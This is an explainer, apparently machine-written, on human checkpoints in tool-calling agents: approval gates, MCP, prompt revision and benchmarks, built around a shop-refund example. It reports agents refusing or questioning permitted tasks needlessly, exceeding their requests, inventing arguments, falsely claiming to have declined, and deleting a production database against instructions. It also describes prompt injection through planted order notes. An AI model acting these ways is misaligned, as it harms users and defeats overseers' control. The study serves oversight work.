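# Prompt refinement, clarifying questions and human approval of tool calls in language-model agents

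## How a function-calling agent works and where people can step in

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using other software, such as an order database, a payment system or a mailbox. It uses this software through function calling, in which the model outputs a structured request, or tool call, that names a function and gives its arguments, and software outside the model executes it. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that builds and configures it, and its users are the people who give it tasks. Both can shape what the agent does by revising its instructions, answering its questions, and approving, changing or refusing a tool call before it runs. A checkpoint is a point where the agent's work stops for a person's input or judgment.

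OpenAI added function calling to its models on 13 June 2023. In a blog note published that day, titled *OpenAI*, Willison (2023) described how developers send definitions of their functions to the model, get back a description of the one to call, and run it in their own code. The idea that software and users should share the initiative is much older. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation, where people operate the objects on the screen themselves. He illustrated this with LookOut, an email assistant that, according to Mutlu's summary, decided when to help schedule a meeting.

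### The loop, on one refund

For example, a shop's support agent might have three tools: `find_orders`, which lists a customer's orders, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`, which pays money back, and `send_email`. A customer with two orders writes "refund my last order". Order A-101, for €40, arrived yesterday, and the customer placed order A-102, for €250, today. "Last" could mean A-102, the most recent purchase, or A-101, the most recent delivery.

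Before any customer writes, the operator has prepared two kinds of text. The system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions, for instance the shop's refund rules. The tool descriptions tell the model what tools exist. Each consists of a name, an explanation and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments with their types. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the description of the refund tool could look like this:

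```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the customer's original payment method.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. A-101"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
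  }
}
```

OpenAI's system inserts these descriptions into the system message, so they count toward the limit on how much text the model can handle at once, and the operator pays for them as input. The model gets little else about the tool. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, Claude receives the schema and the results but never the code behind them. If the shop's refund code also emailed a receipt, a model given only the description above would have no information about that receipt and might well send a second one.

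The loop then runs as follows.

1. The shop's software sends the model the system prompt, the three tool descriptions and the customer's message.
2. The model returns a call to `find_orders`.
3. The software runs the call against the order database and gets back A-101 and A-102.
4. The software sends the model the whole conversation again, now with the call and its result at the end.
5. The model returns another call, or ordinary text for the customer.
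6. If it was a call, the software executes it and goes back to step 4. If it was text, the loop stops.

Suppose that at step 5 the model takes "last" to mean the order from today. Its output, slightly simplified, is this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_2",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "A-102", "amount": 250}
}
```

The software uses the `call_id` to match the result to the right call later. The `name` field specifies which function to run, and `arguments` contains the values to run it with. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments conform to the schema, so a call can't omit the amount or include an invented field. Strict mode can't ensure that the model picks the right one of the two orders, because a refund of €40 on A-101 would also fit the schema.

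### Why software can hold a call

The JSON above is only text, and no money moves until the shop's software acts on it. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code under the operator's control runs between the model's output and the payment system. That code can execute the call, change an argument, discard the call, or hold it while a person reviews it. The wait does not affect the model, which computes nothing until the next request arrives.

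This depends on the operator's software executing the call. Some tools run on the model provider's machines instead. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the operator's application receives the response. An operator can decide beforehand whether to enable such a tool, but generally cannot stop a particular call. A shop that wants someone to check each refund therefore needs to run `issue_refund` in its own software, or through a service that waits for confirmation.

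A model can return several calls in a single response, and OpenAI advises developers to write their software to expect this. If `issue_refund` and `send_email` arrive together and the shop holds only the refund for approval, the customer may receive an email confirming a payment that nobody has approved. OpenAI lets operators limit the model to one call per turn, which prevents this problem but requires more round trips.

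### Calls that read and calls that write

Holding every call for approval would make the agent slow and tiresome to use, with little benefit for many calls. `find_orders` is a read call because it fetches information without changing the order database. `issue_refund` and `send_email` are write calls because they change something outside the agent. The model can search again if it searches for the wrong orders, but if it refunds the wrong one, the shop has paid out €250 on an order that the customer may want to keep.

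OpenAI made this distinction in its 2023 announcement. In a Chinese translation posted on Tencent Cloud, the company advises developers to ask for user confirmation before actions with real-world effects, such as sending email, posting online or making a purchase. OpenAI also warns there that untrusted data in a tool's output can lead a model to take unintended actions. This attack is now known as prompt injection: someone plants text in content the agent reads so that the agent follows that person's instructions. For example, if customers can attach notes to their orders, `find_orders` will return those notes to the model, and a malicious note could lead to a harmful write call later, even though the read call itself does no harm to the database.

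A read call can also disclose information. A search sent to an outside service includes the search terms, which may contain a customer's name or address. "Read" means only that the call doesn't change the system it queries, so an operator who assumes that read calls are safe will miss this risk.

### The Model Context Protocol

The shop in the example might write all three tools itself, but many operators connect tools that others have written, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic launched this open standard in November 2024, according to the media company Bertelsmann. Its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they published the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

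Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from servers, which offer tools, data and prompt templates. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a client. It requests the list of available tools through the client (`tools/list`), gives their descriptions to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server (`tools/call`). A payment company could run a server that offers `issue_refund`, and any shop's agent could then use it without custom code.

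This arrangement gives the operator two places to put a person. One is the host, which receives each call before the server does. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show users the inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. The protocol doesn't prescribe a particular form of interaction, so whether anyone sees a call depends on how the host's developers built it.

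The other place where people can step in is the server, which can respond to a call by requesting something from the user first, such as a missing argument or a confirmation. The host collects the answer and resends the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the July announcement, wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to check with the user before running a query that deletes data. In the refund example, the payment company's server could prompt the customer to confirm €250 for A-102, even if the shop's software had let the call through.

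MCP also lets servers label tools by whether they read or write. `readOnlyHint` means that a tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it. Two more labels cover whether a repeated call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside parties. Without labels, a host should assume that a tool writes and may destroy something. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explained in March that the labels are most often used to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. They also acknowledged a weakness, which is that the server's own author writes the labels. A server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so a host has to treat the labels as untrusted unless it has grounds to trust the server. Many servers also ship without any labels.

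### What the model can do at each turn

The model decides whether to make a tool call that could be held for approval. At each turn it can call a tool, ask the user a question, answer, or say that it cannot help. After `find_orders` returns two orders, the support agent could go ahead with A-102 or ask the customer a clarifying question ("A-101 or A-102?"). If the customer only wanted to know how long refunds take, a plain answer would be enough. If the customer asked to change the delivery address of A-102, the agent should say that it has no tool for that.

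A tool call arrives in its own format, so the surrounding software can easily recognize it. Questions, answers and most statements that the agent can't do the task all arrive as text and end the loop, so the software can't easily tell them apart. A rule such as "hold every refund" is therefore easy to program, but "make sure it asked first" is much harder.

Operators can also narrow the model's options. By default, OpenAI's models may call any number of tools or none, but operators can require at least one call or a call to a specific tool. If an operator forces the support agent to call `issue_refund`, the model can't ask a clarifying question and has to fill in `order_id` even if it doesn't know the order number.

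Models make mistakes about when to call a tool, even when little is at stake. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a web search tool and 500 requests to describe people, things and other entities taken from real chat logs. They scored each model without the tool, with the tool on every request, and with the model deciding for itself. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since succeeded by the GPT-6 series, scored 0.85 with no searches, 0.86 with a search every time, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. An ideal policy would have scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the requests and the ideal policy on 39%, so it searched nearly as often as it should have, but on the wrong requests. No real agent could match the ideal policy, which Wu and colleagues computed afterward by taking the better of two recorded outcomes. The test also covers only read calls, where a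 mistake can waste money or reduce accuracy. Still, the result is a reason for caution about letting a model decide when to call a tool that pays out money.

The When2Call benchmark is closer to the support agent's situation, because it tests whether a model can tell when to call a tool, respond directly or ask for clarification. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, converted 300 of its items to speech and tested seven models that accept audio on them. The best, GPT-Realtime-1.5, scored 71.9. Some of its errors may come from mishearing the requests.

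### Where a person can act on the refund

The operator can first step in before the customer writes anything, by revising the system prompt. For example, the operator can add a sentence telling the agent to ask which order a customer means whenever more than one could fit. That sentence then affects every later conversation, but the operator must have anticipated the problem or already seen it happen.

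Once `find_orders` has returned two orders, the customer can step in by answering a question about which one "last" refers to. Only the customer knows, and one short message is enough to answer. The shop could also avoid having the model choose the order. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the customer picks A-101 from a menu, the shop's code can pass that order number directly to the refund function, so the model can't write the wrong one.

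Before its first write call, the agent could also present a plan to refund €250 for A-102 and then email a confirmation. The customer or a shop employee can correct both steps at once. But the plan is only text from the model, so the agent can still carry out different steps unless the software compares its later calls with the plan.

An approval gate is software that holds a call until a reviewer approves, edits or refuses it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, documentation for a widely used agent toolkit, describes a version that saves the agent's state and can wait for days. The reviewer sees the order number and amount that will go to the payment system, which a plan can't guarantee. The errors a reviewer can catch depend on who the reviewer is. An employee can check that A-102 cost €250 and that the shop's rules allow a refund, but can't tell from the call that the customer meant the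 parcel that came yesterday. The customer would notice that mistake immediately.

A person can still inspect the result after the call has run, but by then they can only try to repair any mistake. The shop can try to recover the €250, refund the €40 on A-101 and write to apologise, but it can't unsend the first email.

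## Revising instructions and tool descriptions after failed runs

When the support agent refunds A-102 but the customer meant A-101, the customer can object in the same conversation, but that correction helps only that customer. To prevent the same mistake in later conversations, the operator revises the system prompt or the tool descriptions, usually in a cycle. The operator collects failed runs, finds the first wrong step in each, identifies the text that led to it, edits that text, and reruns the agent on saved cases to see whether the edit helped.

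### From a failed run to an edit

A saved case has to contain enough to replay the situation and grade the result. For the refund, it needs the customer's message, the contents of the order database at the time, and the correct outcome, a €40 refund on A-101 and nothing else. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of retail and airline customer service built on this principle. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see, and code then compares the final database with the correct one, so the conversation can take any course. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can issue a return without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires and still leave the database in the right state. An operator who wants the agent to ask first has to grade the conversation as well.

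The step that someone complains about often comes after the first wrong one. In the refund run, the customer sees an email confirming €250, but the email only reports a mistake that the agent had already made. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a model to pick out the critical step of a failed run, and its rules also work for a person reading logs. The critical step is the first one where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and didn't, excluding later steps that merely repeat or spread the mistake. By this standard, the call to `find_orders` was fine, and the call to `issue_refund` is the one to fix.

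Failures in long runs are much harder to trace. An ordinary program usually stops with an error where it fails, but an agent can carry on, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes early bad decisions whose effects appear many steps later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls manual tracing impractical for runs of dozens or hundreds of steps. Automatic tracing is still weak. On a set of hand-built failed runs, *FALAT* (2026) found the decisive step 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method. Both used DeepSeek V3.2 and may do better with the stronger models now available. Unless they do much better, a person has to check each suggestion.

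Next the operator decides what to edit. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the operator checks the tool descriptions first. If it chose the right tool but wrote the amount as "40 euros" where the payment system expects a number, the schema is too loose. A rule that applies to several tools, such as what to do when a request fits two orders, belongs in the system prompt. Some failures can't be fixed by rewording. If `find_orders` returned order numbers without delivery dates, the model had no data showing that a parcel arrived yesterday, and the shop would have to change its code.

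In the refund run the tool was right and the call was well formed, but no instruction covered the case of two matching orders. The operator therefore adds a rule to the system prompt, and tightens the tool's own text at the same time:

```diff
  System prompt
+ If a request could refer to more than one order, list those orders
+ and ask the customer which one they mean before changing anything.
```

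  issue_refund: description
- Refund an order to the customer's original payment method.
+ Refund one order to the customer's original payment method. Use only
+ when the customer wants money back, not for exchanges or for
+ questions about refunds. Returns a refund number.

  issue_refund: order_id
- Order number, e.g. A-101
+ Order number exactly as find_orders returned it, e.g. A-101

  issue_refund: amount
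- Amount in euros
+ Amount in euros, at most the total of the order in order_id
```

If the shop holds refunds for approval, the system prompt should also mention that. *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls*, from the documentation for the workflow automation product n8n, advises operators to list the tools that need approval and explain how the agent should respond to a refusal, for instance by informing the user or suggesting an alternative.

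### Automatic rewriting of tool descriptions

The new text for `issue_refund` follows a pattern that Guo, Dong and colleagues found across thousands of tools (*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, 2026). They sort the useful content of a description into five kinds: when to use the tool and when not to, which values must come from another tool, what the tool returns, what limits apply to each argument, and which arguments depend on each other. Their opening example is a tool that looks up the year a scientific work was published. Asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, an agent passed the plausible but wrong title "Law of Universal Gravitation". Once the description specified the "full title", the agent passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

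Guo and colleagues trained a model to write such descriptions from a tool's existing description and schema. They ran an agent on 991 tools, improved the descriptions using its failures, and trained the model to reproduce the improved versions. The model was mostly given summaries of the runs early in training but mostly not later, so it had to predict from the schema what tends to go wrong. On tools it had never seen, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on multi-step requests rose from 33.5% to 44.6%. But most of the benefit seems to come from writing a careful description at all, since a simpler rewrite by a model following general documentation guidelines reached 41.5% and did slightly better than the trained model on single-step requests.

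Similar evidence comes from a group-chat agent deployed at Microsoft, which chooses among nine skills, such as email or people search, by their descriptions. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) gave a model each skill's current description, along with requests that had reached the skill by mistake and requests that it should have received, and asked for a new description. The agent averaged 79.2 on F1, a score that penalises both misdirected and missed requests, after one rewrite per skill, and the same after up to ten rounds. Hand-tuned descriptions scored 79.4. For the one skill they timed, the work took 3.8 minutes instead of 120.

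Rewriting the descriptions didn't help when two skills were meant to handle the same requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one warning sign of this overlap is a new description that does well on the requests used to write it but much worse on fresh ones. The operator then has to redraw the boundary between the skills or add a routing rule, because further editing won't separate them.

### Wordings meant to keep an agent to its task

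Some agents fail by doing more than the user asked, even when every argument in their tool calls is correct. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a line in the prompt can prevent this. Its benchmark covers eight areas with private data, including banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each. The reference for each request is the smallest set of tools that satisfies its literal wording. For example, a request for an account balance needs one call, so a banking agent that also fetches transactions and card details has made two calls too many. Two annotators labelled 240 requests independently and agreed closely (Cohen's κ = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Paraphrases brought the total to 720, divided equally among precise, moderately specific and vague requests.

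Zhang and colleagues tested seven models (three Qwen models, two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code), running each three times on every request. They did not test any of the leading American models. With an ordinary prompt, every model called too many tools, from 1.18 times the necessary number for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The models called about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed on vague requests, but almost no extra tools on precise ones.

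The researchers then tried five additions to the prompt. The table gives averages over the seven models. The middle column is the number of tools called divided by the number needed, and the last is the share of needed tools that the agent called.

| Addition to the prompt | Called ÷ needed | Needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| A list of the exact tools permitted for this request | 0.96 | 0.95 |
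| "Only perform actions explicitly requested by the user" | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| First state in one sentence what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| If the request is ambiguous, ask one question before acting | 1.09 | 0.74 |

The permitted-tool list does best in the table by a clear margin, but it requires someone to know which tools each request needs before the agent starts. An operator who knew that would have little need for a model to choose the tools. When Zhang and colleagues added surplus tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. A standing list of everything a support agent might need would therefore help much less than the table suggests.

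Asking for the minimum removed most of the excess calls, but also some needed ones. The completion figure for the clarifying question is low partly because the benchmark provides no answer to the agent's question and counts the unmade calls as missing. Restating the user's intent appears to make results slightly worse on average, but that average depends on one model. DeepSeek-v3 went from 1.18 to 1.65 while also making many more of the calls it needed, and the other six models barely changed or improved a little.

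A more elaborate prompt, SelfAudit, has the agent list its planned calls, tie each to specific words in the request, and remove those it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests with four of the models, it reduced the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68. Nearly all of the reduction came from the removal step. The ratio fell to 1.74 when agents only had to filter their calls, but rose to 2.42 when they only had to justify them.

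Users don't mind some of these extra calls. People who rated 340 of them would not have wanted 71% and would have welcomed 12%. For vague requests, the unwanted share fell to 64%. OverAct concerns access to private data, so its ratios shouldn't be applied to write calls such as refunds.

### Human judgment inside automatic prompt search

An operator can use software to propose and test hundreds of prompts instead of trying five by hand. Most such methods need a score for every prompt, which is often unavailable. People find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to score them. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents a search method that uses only these choices.

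1. The user supplies a few examples of the task, or a first prompt, and a language model writes a pool of candidate prompts from them.
2. The algorithm turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It trains a small neural network, h, on all the choices so far. The assumption is that each prompt x has a hidden score u(x), and that the user prefers the response from prompt A to the one from prompt B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))). Training adjusts h until these probabilities, with h in place of u, fit the choices the user has made.
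4. As the first prompt of the next pair, it takes the candidate with the highest h(x).
5. As the second, it takes the candidate with the highest h(x) + ν·s(x). The term s(x) measures uncertainty, and it grows the more x differs from the first prompt and from the pairs already compared. The constant ν sets how much to explore.
6. It runs both prompts, shows the user the two responses, and records which one the user prefers.
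7. It returns to step 3 until the budget of questions runs out. Then it trains h once more and reports the prompt with the highest h(x) among those it has tried.

Under this formula, two equally good prompts each win half the time, and a prompt whose hidden score is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of which prompt is better, so the network is trained on all the choices together.

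The search beat three alternatives on average over 30 instruction-writing tasks, but no person took part in those tests. Lin and colleagues computed each prompt's accuracy on labelled examples and drew simulated choices from the formula in step 3. Real users may be less consistent or change what they want halfway through.

A choice between two responses also doesn't explain why one was preferred. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that can use such explanations. Each round, it runs a prompt on a few cases, gives a language model the full record, including tool calls and any written feedback, and asks it to revise the prompt. It keeps the revision only if the score on those cases improves. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one case, so the only prompt that handles split payments, for example, stays in the pool even if its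 average score is poor. The feedback can include a grader's comment, such as "refunded the newest order, customer meant the delivered one". On the paper's six automatically scored tasks, GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs. Those results don't show how much human comments add.

The more recent *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reduces people's role further by having a model make the pairwise choices, so that people only write the criteria. This saves labour, but a prompt can then satisfy the criteria in a way their author never intended. On a set of difficult instruction-following tasks, a model acting as judge flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts for this, compared with 86% of those from TextGrad, an older optimiser. TextGrad's prompts also grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length, which makes them hard for an operator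 to read or correct.

### Criteria that change during grading

All of these methods assume that somebody can state what a good run is. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners as they tried to do this. They used a tool that suggested grading criteria, asked them to mark outputs as good or bad, and chose automatic checks that matched their marks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, and some went back to revise earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

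This could happen at the shop. An employee starts with one criterion, that the agent refunds the right order. After twenty runs, the employee sees the agent ask "which order?" to a customer who has only one, finds this irritating, and starts marking needless questions as failures. Some of the earlier passes would now fail. If nobody regrades them, the scores used to judge the next prompt edit will mix two standards, and part of any change in the score will come from the grader.

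Researchers have since tried to discover criteria automatically. *RubricCraft* (2026) derives them from the points on which several attempts at the same task differ, rather than from a user's grades. Such criteria may not match what people want. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model split grading rubrics into parts and clarify the parts that a panel of model judges disagreed on most, without human labels. This increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with people. An operator who uses model judges therefore still needs some runs that people have graded recently.

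### Success on every run

Even with settled criteria, one pass on a saved case is weak evidence, because the same agent may fail that case on another run. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of single runs of a task has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight of eight runs. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for the same agent and eight runs is almost 100%. Pass@k is suitable when a programmer can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but not when an agent issues refunds for a shop, which can't issue eight and keep the best.

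To estimate pass^k for a case, an operator runs the case n times, counts the c successes, and computes C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 36/45, or 0.8.

The 43% figure applies when every case has the same 90% chance of success. If half the cases always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 is 58%. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run and about 25% on all eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the agent must have completed some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. An operator can sort saved cases by how often they fail. If a case fails every time, the agent probably lacks a rule or a piece of information, while occasional failures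 may come from an ambiguous instruction.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Their measures include whether the agent still succeeds when a user rewords a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Saved cases should include such variants, or the operator may tune the prompt to one customer's phrasing.

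### Testing the edit

Suppose the shop has 50 saved cases and the agent passed 41 of them before the edit. The edit fixes 7 cases and breaks 3, so the agent now passes 45. The pass rate rises from 82% to 90%, which looks like a good result.

The 40 cases with unchanged results don't help decide which version is better, so the two-sided sign test uses only the 10 that changed. If the edit had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The chance of 7 or more fixes in 10 would then be 176/1024, or about 0.17, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to p ≈ 0.34. An edit with no effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The edit may still be a good one, but 50 cases are too few to tell. A 9-to-1 split would have given p ≈ 0.02, as would the same 7-to-3 ratio on 200 cases, with 28 fixed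 and 12 broken.

Splits like this are common. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tracked individual test items through automatic prompt optimisation. In one of their nine comparisons, exactly 7 items were fixed and 3 broken, a gain of 10.5 percentage points on 38 items. In another, 17 of 49 legal questions switched between right and wrong, but the total number correct changed by only one. A third, with 12 fixed and 2 broken, would pass the sign test at p ≈ 0.01.

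Mitra and Mahmud also found that prompts improved by an average of 7.9 points on the cases that guided the search and 5.2 points on cases set aside. In one experiment, accuracy reached 95.3% when the optimiser had access to the test questions, compared with 73.4% when it did not. An operator should therefore set aside some saved cases before writing the edit and use them only for the final comparison.

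The count also gives every case equal weight, so someone has to read the cases that the edit broke. If the seven fixes are better-worded replies and one of the three new failures is a €250 refund to the wrong person, the operator should reject the edit whatever the p-value.

### What instructions cannot do

Even an edit that passes all of these tests only changes how likely a call is. The new sentence is just one part of the model's input, and the model can still make the forbidden call. In OverAct, the prompt with a permitted-tool list told the model to call no other tools, yet Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-v4-Pro still occasionally accessed private data through unlisted ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite a more damaging case, in which the AI assistant of the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

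Even a low error rate also produces regular mistakes when an agent makes many calls. If better instructions reduce wrong refunds from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, a shop that handles 5,000 refunds a month will still pay about five of them wrongly. If a call must never run, the operator needs a rule outside the model, enforced by the software that executes the call.

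## What goes wrong when a request is vague

The support agent's rule to ask which order a customer means deals with one kind of vague request. A request is vague if it leaves open something the agent must know to choose a tool or fill in its arguments. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave ten volunteers the specifications of 100 web services and had each write one request for every service. They sorted the faulty requests among the resulting 1,000 into four types, shown here with examples from the refund agent.

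| Fault | Share of faulty requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | 56.0% | "Refund part of A-101, the lamp is scratched." The customer gives no amount. |
| False assumption | 17.3% | "A-101 never arrived, so refund it." The database shows that it came yesterday. |
| Task beyond the tools | 15.3% | "Refund A-101 to my new card." The tool only pays back to the original payment method. |
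| Ambiguous reference | 11.3% | "Refund my last order." Two orders fit. |

A shop's customers probably leave out even more than the volunteers did, because the volunteers had the specifications in front of them and customers have never seen the schema of `issue_refund`.

The agent can tell that the amount is missing by comparing the message with the schema before it calls any tool. The tool description also shows that a refund to a new card is impossible, but a model may overlook this and call `issue_refund` because it resembles the request. The agent can detect the false assumption and the ambiguous reference only after it looks up the orders. Strict mode doesn't help with any of these faults, since an invented amount fits the schema as well as the right one.

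### Invented arguments

To measure what models do with such requests, Wang and colleagues rewrote 200 clear ones from ToolBench, an existing collection of tool-use tasks, by hand to introduce the four faults. For each request in the new benchmark, NoisyToolBench, they recorded the question an agent should ask, the user's answer, and the tool calls the agent should then make. A program plays the user. If the agent's question is close enough in meaning to the expected one, the program gives the recorded answer. Otherwise, it replies that it can't provide more information.

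With an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o asked the expected question for 52% of requests with a missing argument, 18% of ambiguous requests and 12% of those containing an error. It recognised only 10% of tasks that its tools couldn't complete. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to make up the missing value. They attributed this to training models to predict the next piece of text, but didn't test that explanation.

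When GPT-4o was told to check each request and ask before calling a tool, the four figures rose to 90%, 80%, 60% and 92%. The calls improved less. For requests with a missing argument, GPT-4o made the correct calls 58% of the time, up from 48%, so it often asked the right question and still got the call wrong. Without the extra instruction, the reasoning model o3-mini asked none of the expected questions, yet it made the correct calls for 16% of the requests with a missing argument. Because guesses are sometimes right, guessing is harder to spot in a log of successful runs.

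Small models still invent arguments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a small model's results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. On turns that withheld a required argument, the model succeeded 15.5% of the time, and 22.5% after training on tasks that included asking for missing information. In a sample of failures, it called the function closest in topic to the request and filled in values the user had never given. Training it to decline when it lacked a suitable tool didn't carry over to the leaderboard, where a plausibly named function is always available. On one set of prompts that no function could answer, it declined 74.4% of the time before training and 66.4% after.

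### Acting and holding back

Every request in NoisyToolBench is faulty, so an agent that questioned everything would look good on it. A shop also needs to know how often the agent bothers customers whose requests were clear. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask a question about the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the data or the tools. "Refund €15 of A-101" and "Refund part of A-101" would make such a pair. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random can't score above 25%.

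The agents worked in 42 sandboxes, restricted environments that kept their calls away from real mailboxes and bank accounts. The sandboxes offered 541 tools through the Model Context Protocol, 176 of which changed something. Software generated the sandboxes and the tasks, and three people who checked 100 of the pairs rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed. About half the pairs asked for a change, such as sending an email, and the rest asked for a report. When an agent should have held back from a change, it passed only if it didn't make the write call and said that it was declining or needed an answer. A program checked the calls, and GPT-5.4 judged the final message.

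Liu and colleagues tested 17 models: six from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, two from Google and six with downloadable weights. The table shows a selection, with the average over all 17 in the last row.

| Model | Failed when it should act | Failed when it should hold back | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 34.8% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.9% | 21.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.7% | 38.8% | 52.6% |
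| GPT-5 | 25.7% | 29.9% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5 | 17.8% | 37.9% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 56.0% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.1% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 55.2% | 33.3% |
| Average of 17 | 19.4% | 40.9% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are effectively tied, since the scores for passing both tasks are uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. But they would cause different problems for a shop. Opus needlessly declined or asked a question on 18.8% of the tasks it should have carried out, and this accounts for most of its errors on those tasks. Gemini asked less often and made more errors on tasks where it should have stopped.

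Newer models are more capable than these, but not necessarily better at judging when to stop. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, failures to act fell by half, while failures to hold back rose from 30% to 39%. Within each model, success on one task of a pair did not predict success on the other.

The 40.9% figure also covers failures of very different severity. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent made no harmful call but stopped without saying why. In 19.7% it went ahead, and in another 2.6% it acted or delivered the report and then claimed to have declined. A silent stop costs the shop no money, but it leaves the customer waiting for a refund that won't arrive.

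Averaged over the models, agents got both tasks right for 67% of the pairs where the tools were insufficient, 51% of those with a missing argument and 39% of those with an ambiguous action. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, at 28%. It includes false assumptions, as when a user says a meeting is at 2 pm but the calendar has it at 3 pm. In the categories where only a tool's output revealed the problem, 74% of failed runs had received that output and continued anyway. Liu and colleagues treat this mostly as a failure to comply. But a model can also receive a result without connecting it to the request, and the logs alone aren't enough to distinguish the two failures.

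In one run, a request for World Bank data didn't specify a year, and Gemini 3 Flash picked 2020 without saying so. In five cases with ambiguous wording, such as "finalize", which could mean save or send, no model pointed out the ambiguity, although some happened to choose the safer reading. Opus made the opposite mistake when it insisted on a customer account ID it didn't need, even though the request gave the order number.

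The models held back correctly slightly less often on tasks involving a change (58.5%) than on tasks asking for a report (61.8%), even though a write call might warrant more caution. Three of them tried to transfer $5,000,000 from an account containing $4,825.33, and the transfers failed only because the balance was too low.

Telling an agent to be careful helps some models and harms others. Liu and colleagues added a policy to the system prompt that required the agent to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if it found any. Gemini 3 Flash went from 40.1% of pairs right to 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 36.9% to 58.2%. Opus, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% as the share of tasks it should have carried out but instead refused or asked about rose to 40.7%. An operator who moves a prompt from one model to another has to test again for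 both missed problems and needless refusals or questions.

### Details that arrive late

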